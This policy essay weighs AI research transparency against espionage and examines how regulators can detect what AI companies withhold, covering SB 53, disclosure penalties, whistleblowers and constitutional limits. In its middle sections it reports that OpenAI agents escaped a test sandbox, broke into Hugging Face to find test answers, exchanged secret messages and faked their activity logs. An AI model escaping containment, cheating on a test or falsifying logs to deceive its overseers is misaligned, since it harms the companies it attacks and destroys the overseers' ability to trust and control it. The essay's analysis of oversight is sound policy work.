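Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate spying saved two to three years. Gordin doubts that it saved that much, because Soviet scientists put a lot of effort into checking the stolen data. He thinks it's an open question whether spying saved any time at all, but accepts that it "surely saved much uncertainty".

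GAA's essay defends Holloway's estimate by arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. It adds that even a small gain may have changed history. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans. Holloway's figure seems to be an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but it is reasonable.

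Full publication in 1945 would probably not have brought the Soviet test much further forward, because the Soviet Union was desperately short of uranium, which American blueprints could not supply. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov believed that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

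### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips are the closest modern equivalent of uranium. A country can know how to build something but lack the material, as the Soviet Union did. The Epoch AI analysis found that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that this is common. For example, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew as researchers used more computing power. A small group that stole the idea would have gained much less from it than a company with a large datacenter.

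This makes published methods less useful to a small covert project, but not much less useful to a rival state such as China, which already has enough computing power to use most methods that depend on scale.

Some knowledge is also difficult to write down. Experienced researchers develop what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls "taste", a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Spies cannot easily capture this by photographing documents. The Soviet Union could bring its agents home but had trouble trusting them, whereas an AI company can hire someone from a competitor.

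Publication might pass on more of this knowledge than theft would. Under total research transparency, outsiders could study failed experiments as well as successful ones, and see which ideas a good team had abandoned. Over time they would learn some of the judgement that stolen documents leave out.

### How much more would leak

The AI Futures Project has guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of its regimes. The last column below converts these guesses into computing power. It assumes that new methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 100, and that half of this progress would reduce it by a factor of 10.

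| Regime | Progress leaked | Extra leak under total transparency | Computing power a covert project would need (leader = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | None | About 5 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 20 percentage points | About 11 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 53 percentage points | About 52 |

On these figures, most of what would leak under full openness would also leak under filtered transparency, mainly through researchers' memories. This supports the group's view that secrecy about algorithms protects less than people expect. But the extra 20 points leaked under full openness would still help a covert project, which in this example could manage with about 40 per cent as much computing power.

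The guesses depend on how much progress comes from ideas that anyone can copy after reading about them, such as a new model architecture, and how much comes from large datasets that would remain closed. Because of those datasets, only about two-thirds of progress is estimated to leak even under total transparency. If data matters as much as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* suggests, that figure may be too high.

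The group calls the figures "very rough", says its members are not security experts, and would like experts to make their own forecasts. A small change in the middle figure would alter the conclusion considerably. If 30 per cent leaked under filtered transparency, openness would add 37 points, but if 60 per cent leaked, it would add 7.

The figures also leave out timing, a gap the group acknowledges. Published methods reach everyone immediately, but a method that spreads through spies or departing employees may take months, and the thief may not know whether to trust it. In a close race, a six-month delay could matter more than the share of methods that eventually leaks.

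None of the percentages describes the companies as they are now. Their researchers go home every night and often change jobs, so more might leak now than would under filtered transparency. But filtered transparency would place Chinese auditors inside American research sites, which companies don't currently allow. Nobody can say with confidence how much openness would add to what already leaks.

### Would openness have prevented recent thefts?

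In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them in its datacenters, while building ties to technology companies in China. Total research transparency might have made some of this software public, but the proposal concerns AI research and would not clearly cover chip designs. Publishing any material it did cover would have prevented the crime, but Google would still have lost its secrets, since the same companies could have read them for free.

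Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a different problem because it needs no access to the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both accusations come from American developers with a commercial interest in restricting their competitors, but the method is well known.

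Open research would not have stopped these campaigns, because the companies allegedly wanted the model's answers. It might even make distillation easier, because under Plan A outsiders could request the written reasoning of AI systems at research sites. If exchanges average 4 kilobytes, 16 million of them come to 64 gigabytes, which a channel carrying one megabyte a second could release to everyone in about 18 hours. Regulators would have to limit these requests, which would keep some of the material secret. The Institute for Progress instead wants several federal agencies to help companies counter distillation, which would remain a problem under any of the transparency regimes.

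Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all leading American AI laboratories. This is the most alarming claim and the hardest to check. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including current and former laboratory employees, and some insiders had told them earlier that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher repeated a joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because of all the spying.

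Much of this evidence comes from people the report does not name, so outsiders cannot judge how much they knew. "Penetrated" could also mean anything from one employee who passes on gossip to continuous access to the weights. The known cases make it plausible that China has sources at some of these companies, but they don't establish that it has penetrated every one. The brothers also use the claim to argue for a much more secure national project.

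Even if they are right, open research would only partly solve the problem. An agent who no longer needed to report on algorithms could still steal weights or sabotage a training run. Harris and Harris consider sabotage a real possibility if an American company comes close to superintelligence.

Limited disclosure would help with another of their complaints, that China may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. The Manhattan Project had a similar weakness. Groves worked hard to hide its cost from Congress, and succeeded, while Soviet spies sent its designs to Moscow. A company can also hide a lot from its own government and public without being well defended against spies. Requiring it to brief officials would leave the government better informed, and would give spies little if the officials kept the information secure.

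Openness could also reduce the need to investigate employees. Harris and Harris worry that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, but suspicion based on nationality can be unjust and backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. If companies published their methods, they could limit strict vetting to the people who handle weights and other protected material.

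Some spies would also lose their motive. In 1944 Hall told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union should keep up with work on the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. An AI researcher might leak a method for a similar reason, or because they believe software should be open. People with these motives would have no reason to leak what was already public. But money is probably a stronger motive in private companies than it was on the Manhattan Project, and a ban on secrecy would not affect someone who steals model weights for money.

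### Spying and hostility

GAA and the commenter also disagreed about whether spying makes rivals more hostile. The commenter thought its effect was insignificant, because even allies spy on each other and governments' protests are mostly ritual. Companies get angry about industrial espionage, but it may not change how hard they compete. The commenter expected nearly all the hostility in an AI race to come from rivals wanting to own the results, or believing that the other side's AI would be worse than one with random goals.

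GAA replied that governments have already allowed for the spying they assume is going on. But discovering an unexpected spy in a sensitive position can make relations much worse. The Western allies' discovery in 1946 that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance that governments would put nuclear weapons under international control.

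GAA's distinction is persuasive, but the Cold War had much deeper causes, as GAA accepts. Spying probably does the most damage when two governments are undecided about cooperating, because discovering it gives opponents of an agreement a good argument. The United States and China could be in that position if they negotiated something like Plan A.

Openness would remove the grievance over stolen methods, but the two sides would still argue about weights, distillation and smuggled chips. Publishing research could also create resentment if only one side did it. And if both sides had promised to be open, discovering a covert project would feel like a betrayal, whereas today it would confirm what each side already suspects.

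Less hostility would justify openness by itself only if the reduction were large. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, when capabilities are public, a law that halved the leader's lead would also have to halve the enmity between rivals just to keep the leader as careful as before. Ending one kind of theft between the United States and China seems unlikely to reduce their enmity that much while they still compete over chips, markets and military power.

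## Can regulators tell what a company is withholding?

A government can use spies to check a rival's disclosures, but a regulator checking a company at home has to rely on legal powers, most of which are useful only once it knows what to ask for. If a company reports no incidents for a year, there may have been none, the company may have decided that the law didn't cover what happened, or it may be breaking the law. Officials can punish it only in the last case, and only if they learn of the incident.

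Companies can withhold a lot without clearly breaking any rule. A company can read a definition narrowly enough to exclude an incident, or take months to work out what happened before reporting anything. It can redact documents, or answer only the exact question officials asked. It can also decide not to run a test, so it has no result to hand over. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, for example, the summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers send to California cover "any assessment" a company has made, and the company may replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one.

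Each of these practices becomes unlawful at some point. For example, a company cannot legally redact a paragraph that is merely embarrassing by calling it a trade secret, but an outsider usually has to see the paragraph to know that this has happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting the environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the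 test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The first warning came from the victim, a technology company with people watching its servers. A small business might never have noticed the attack, or might have blamed it on an ordinary criminal.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual injury or catastrophic harm, so they did not apply to the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Such an incident must meet all three conditions in the table. The evidence about secret messages and false logs became public only after they wrote the paper.

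| Condition in SB 53 | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | The agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The test measured hacking on set tasks, not deception or attacks on real companies | The agents were taking a safety test, with their usual filters off |
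| It demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents escaped control and carried out an attack that nobody had ordered | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the state office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes him but does not report which condition he thought was not met.

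The case for reporting became stronger later that month, when METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published their investigation. Faking an activity log is deception on almost any definition, so the first condition looks much easier to meet than it did in July. KQED treats the second condition as a clear obstacle because it reads the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, since the law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception itself, and a hacking test doesn't become one merely because the agents cheated on it.

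The third condition is the hardest. The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but SB 53 counts such events as catastrophic risks only when they could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a small attack of this type makes a large one more likely. The state's conclusion was defensible on August 10, but evidence that came out later makes it harder to defend.

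OpenAI had already made the attack public, so the state did not depend on a report in this case. In other cases, the company would be the first to apply these three conditions, alone and with evidence only it had. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a report before they can tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk, but under SB 53, companies have to settle these questions first. Even when a company must report, the report needs little more than the date and a short description.

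A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That's reasonable, since officials could not investigate every stolen password. But a short confidential notice takes a company very little effort, so the threshold for sending one could be much lower than for a full investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal a dangerous capability or a security failure.

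### Late disclosures

Detrow and Myrow (2026) report in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that an OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

OpenAI found out at some point in August, so the delay until September 10 was between 10 and 40 days. If SB 53 had covered the incident, a report on September 10 would have met its 15-day limit only if OpenAI had found out on August 26 or later. A report that day would have missed the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have adopted for 2027, even if OpenAI had found out on August 31.

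Shorter reporting deadlines would not have reduced the longer delay, which ran from the access in June to its discovery in August. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search its records quickly, and a company that searches slowly can truthfully say it reported on time. To address this, regulators could require companies to monitor agents during testing and to review the records within a fixed period. OpenAI itself has asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

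Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Reuters had also linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. In September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

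Voluntary disclosure can also mislead people about which companies are safest. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their models had escaped from test environments. Meta disclosed incidents later. A company that says nothing may have better controls, or it may not have looked for incidents. If the public and regulators concentrate on companies that admit to problems, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs.

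### Questions without full answers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. He sued the company on November 16. His office said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but had not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

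OpenAI denies that it obstructed the investigation. It told reporters that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times, and it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has yet decided who is right. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings without answering the questions officials most want answered.

The suit is the first by a state over these attacks, but it relies mainly on older laws. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. None of the news reports on the case mentions a claim for penalties under SB 53, and there is no public sign that California has imposed them on any company. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether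 anyone was complying with SB 53.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but it could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement. More importantly, Bonta also wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

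The lawsuit could also reveal more than an incident report would. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Lawyers can ask for internal messages and question employees under oath, then ask again when an answer is incomplete. But discovery begins only after someone knows enough to sue, and the parties could settle before most of the evidence becomes public. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, which at least makes deleting them risky.

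The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. On August 2, the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

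Some of the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent these after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

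Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Even so, a request to a model developer must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The companies' replies do not appear to be public as of early December 2026, so it's too early to say whether these powers produce better information than California's subpoena did.

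The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. The Office easily found the missing summaries because it knew which companies had released models and could see which had not published one.

### What cooperative companies reveal

Even companies that agree to an outside inspection control most of what the inspectors learn. The best example so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, the joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The METR employee who ran the assessment describes the process in Planned Obsolescence.

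METR had to work out its argument about risk before it saw the evidence, then write a fixed set of questions based on that argument and justify each one in advance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, which people cannot read, and all four companies said that theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its whole training process. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints and having to ask the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

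The companies' contacts passed the questions up to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. The companies could then redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the evidence. When the group could talk to others in the field, those people raised many considerations it had missed.

The test of Anthropic's monitoring system was more independent, because METR's David Rein attacked the system himself instead of relying on written answers. But he could not discuss the work with his colleagues. Even in private meetings with his manager over those three weeks, he could not reveal how well it was going. Someone working alone can overlook a weakness that a colleague would notice, and nobody else could check his judgement while he still had access.

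OpenAI also set limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still found the secret messages and the false logs, and reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Even this limited access can produce important evidence, but a regulator deciding whether to punish OpenAI would want to know what the company knew in May and what it did about it, and the terms ruled out most of that.

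The four companies in METR's assessment volunteered, and they probably had less to hide than a company that would refuse. A regulator with no power to set the questions or remove redactions would therefore probably learn less from an unwilling company than METR did from these four.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a disclosure law if the expected penalty for withholding is greater than the gain:

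p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by keeping the information secret.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a plausible size for the largest AI companies in 2026, that is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about ten and a half minutes of the same company's turnover. The table shows how likely punishment must be for the maximum fine to deter a single violation.

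| Gain from withholding | California (up to $1 million) | EU (up to $1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | More than 50% | More than 0.03% |
| $10 million | No chance is high enough | More than 0.7% |
| $100 million | No chance is high enough | More than 6.7% |
| $1 billion | No chance is high enough | More than 67% |

A gain of $100 million is less than one day of this company's revenue, and disclosing a serious incident could delay a new model by weeks. California's penalty is therefore far too small to deter a large developer that expects a real benefit from secrecy. Even 80 violations would cost at most $80 million, and only if the law required a report each time.

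The European figures also overstate the deterrent, because p combines several uncertain steps. Suppose the AI Office has a 30 per cent chance of discovering an omission and a 50 per cent chance of then proving it illegal, and would impose a fifth of the maximum fine. The expected penalty is $45 million, which would not deter a company that gains $100 million from the omission.

The formula leaves out embarrassment, which a company risks whether it discloses an incident or withholds it. Suppose that public knowledge of the incident would cost the company D in lost business, however it comes out. Withholding avoids this cost only if the secret holds, so the law deters withholding when p × (D + F) > D. If D is $100 million and the chance of detection, p, is 25 per cent, the fine, F, has to exceed $300 million. If p doubles to 50 per cent, that threshold falls by two-thirds, to $100 million.

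If reporting an incident to officials in private costs a company $10 million, while a 25 per cent risk of public exposure costs it an expected $25 million, it should report even without a fine. This assumes that reporting would protect the company from later embarrassment, which it may not do completely. The company may also fear that officials will restrict the model. But the example suggests that SB 53 is right to exempt incident reports from public records laws, provided that officials can read them in full.

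Companies do not decide by this formula alone. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack even though California did not think SB 53 required one. Some managers disclose because they feel responsible for the public, and others because they expect the truth to come out anyway. The penalty matters most for companies whose managers would otherwise stay silent.

### How companies comply with other disclosure laws

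American law on clinical trials gives regulators an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. Sponsors have to register many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results there within a year of completing the trial, so anyone can list the trials with missing results.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of the trials on time, and for 64 per cent when late reports were included. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for continuing violations, but the researchers attributed the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect.

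Detection alone was not enough. The study has some good news for AI regulators, because companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials were more likely to comply than those that ran few. A large AI developer with a legal department may also handle routine filings well, but those filings could still omit the most important incident.

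New York City's law on hiring algorithms is closer to SB 53's rules on incidents, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary if they screen candidates with certain automated tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices.

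This does not prove that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some probably did not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Nobody could tell from outside, so the paper calls the result "null compliance" rather than a violation. California's officials are in the same position when a developer sends no incident reports.

Later evidence suggests that the city did not look very hard for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied on complaints but received only two in two years. This was a poor approach for this law, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm played a part.

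The Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by scoring every company on the same questions and giving no credit for silence. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of these disclosures were voluntary at the time, so a low score did not show that a company had broken the law. Since then, SB 53 has taken effect and the EU has gained the power to fine model developers. But the AI Office's 30-odd letters about training data show that many companies still omit information they are required to publish.

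A regulator could use the same method for incidents. Each quarter, every large developer would fill in a form listing particular events, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test or disabling a monitor, and would have to enter a number for each, even if it was zero. A false zero would be easier to punish than silence, because SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company would also have to search its records before signing. It could still lie, but it could no longer claim that it had read a definition differently.

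### Employees as a source

Employees often know about an omission long before a regulator does. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden incident has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 64 per cent. If only five know, it is about 10 per cent. A company that wants to hide something therefore has a strong reason to tell as few people as possible, even though this makes it harder for its staff to prevent a similar incident.

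Many employees already seem willing to speak in public. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, but giving the state evidence against an employer is much riskier than signing a letter with many colleagues.

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

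The restriction matters because the first person to notice an escape may not work on safety. It could be an engineer who maintains the test servers and sees the strange traffic. But "illusion" is too strong a word, because California's general whistleblower law protects nearly any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. The engineer would therefore have some protection if the company had failed to report a critical safety incident.

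But the general law protects employees much less when the company had no duty to report. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. If an engineer had told them about it in July, the engineer could not easily have claimed to be exposing a violation, and might not have qualified for SB 53's additional protection either. Employees therefore have the least protection when they report incidents the law doesn't cover, which are also the incidents officials are least likely to hear about otherwise. California could fix this by protecting anyone, including contractors, who reports a listed event in good faith, even if the company did not have to disclose it.

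Paying whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. The fine for a single violation of SB 53 cannot exceed that amount, so copying the scheme would achieve little unless California also raised its fines. Ten per cent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million, enough to make up for a lost career and unvested shares. Rewards that large might tempt people to delay reporting a small problem until it became a big one, so a regulator would have to reduce the rewards for late reports.

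Employees can report only what they have seen. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs, and the company did not learn of the access to the Australian portal until about two months later. As AI agents take over more of a developer's research, fewer people will be able to notice when something goes wrong. Regulators will then need activity records that the agents cannot alter, and inspectors who can read those records without waiting for the company to select the relevant parts.

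## Legal and political obstacles to forcing disclosure

Tougher penalties and better inspectors help only if legislators can lawfully require disclosure and are willing to vote for it. In the United States, the Constitution limits such requirements in two ways. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and courts can treat a trade secret as property. The First Amendment's protection of free speech includes a right not to speak, so a company can challenge a law that forces it to publish information.

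### Trade secrets as property

The main case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data that had cost it more than $23 million to produce. A 1978 law let the agency disclose much of this data and use it when judging rivals' products. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property.

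The Supreme Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would protect anything a company marked as a trade secret, so publishing data submitted in those years would be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies knew that the agency might disclose what they sent. Even for data from the middle years, Monsanto could seek only money, because the Court would not block the disclosure if the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

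Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and officials could publish the lists if they thought publication might reduce health risks. The state argued that its law was like the pesticide rules because companies could avoid it by not selling cigarettes in Massachusetts. A federal appeals court in Boston ruled against the state. According to the lead opinion, the companies had long relied on legal protection for their recipes, and the state offered them nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product.

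The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and contrasted the case with Monsanto by remarking that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier AI model seems closer to the pesticide. That comparison would be easier to defend in court if Congress required developers to obtain a licence because of the danger and made disclosure a condition of the licence.

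The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has protected trade secrets less than the Boston court. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected a claim that Oregon was taking drug companies' secrets by making them report pricing information. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed on this point, because Oregon had long allowed officials to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. The industry group PhRMA (2026) complained in its petition to the Supreme Court that drug companies could never win a takings claim under this reasoning.

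### Disclosure as compelled speech

Whether free-speech law allows a state to force a company to disclose something depends heavily on what the company would have to say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to include that information. Under the test from that case, a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it is selling, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's aim and not unduly burdensome.

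Two later cases show the limits of that lenient test. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

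In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that made large platforms report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit thought the company would probably win, because the reports would force it to take positions on disputed political questions. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws. The state has to prove that it has a compelling reason and that no narrower rule would do, and few laws pass this test.

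Under an intermediate test, the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than it needs to. The Ninth Circuit used this test when it upheld Oregon's drug-price law. According to PhRMA's petition, the ruling covers all "government reporting requirements" about specific products. If so, a law that requires a company to report facts about a model to officials is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that requires the company's opinions.

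### Three duties compared

The two objections grow at different rates as a mandate becomes more demanding. The table assesses them for three duties, based on these cases.

| Duty | Risk of a successful property claim | Risk of a successful speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Low, if the company may redact trade secrets | Moderate, because the framework includes judgements about disputed dangers |
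| Describing training data | Low for a general summary, higher for details or for models built before the law | Low to moderate, because the description is mostly factual |
| Publishing algorithms | High, especially for methods developed before the law | High, because officials could inspect the methods in confidence |

SB 53 is fairly safe from property claims because it exempts trade secrets and because the public has an overwhelming interest in preventing mass deaths and billion-dollar damage (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The free-speech claim is harder to dismiss. A company that regards an AI catastrophe as science fiction still has to explain in public how it would recognise one coming, which somewhat resembles making a platform define extremism. But the company is describing its own product and procedures, and it can write that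 it thinks the risk is tiny. A court would probably uphold the disclosure duty, though it might be less sympathetic if a state began to dictate how developers describe the danger.

Both objections would apply strongly to an order to publish algorithms. Rivals would use the code much more than customers would, so a state could not easily defend the law as consumer information. A company could also argue that the law demanded more than it needed to, citing the AI Futures Project's own view that filtered transparency, with auditors inside a secured site, would let governments verify a slowdown. To defend full publication, the state would have to show that confidential inspection was not good enough, probably with evidence that auditors had missed something outsiders would have caught.

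### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of these arguments in AI concerns AB 2013, a much milder law that took effect in California on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address at least 12 topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, when it was collected and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. The law covers models released since January 2022 and makes no exception for trade secrets. It has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

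Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on December 29, 2025, and posted its own short summary the next day. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a developer gains an advantage by finding good data its rivals are not using. It argues that full compliance would give competitors "a roadmap" to xAI's methods, and that consumers care more about how well a model performs. The company also claims that the law compels speech, and that it is too vague because it doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs.

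California replies that people need this information to choose between AI products. For example, Hattingh writes that users could tell from the dates of the data whether a model's knowledge is out of date. Researchers could use the sources to find biases, judge whether someone could have planted harmful material, or check whether a model had already seen the questions it was tested on. He concedes that the public's interest is less obvious than with a list of food ingredients, and that disclosing the information to regulators in confidence might satisfy part of it.

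He is more doubtful about xAI's claim that the law would take its secrets. If the company has invented a rule for filtering data, it can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries without suing, so xAI would need to explain why a similar summary would hurt it more. Its best argument is that the law applies to models released as far back as 2022, because a company can avoid new rules by leaving the market but can't undo a past release. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was just beginning when xAI invested in its data, so the company could not reasonably assume that no disclosure rules would follow.

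On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He also noted that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint while arguing that the word was too vague to understand.

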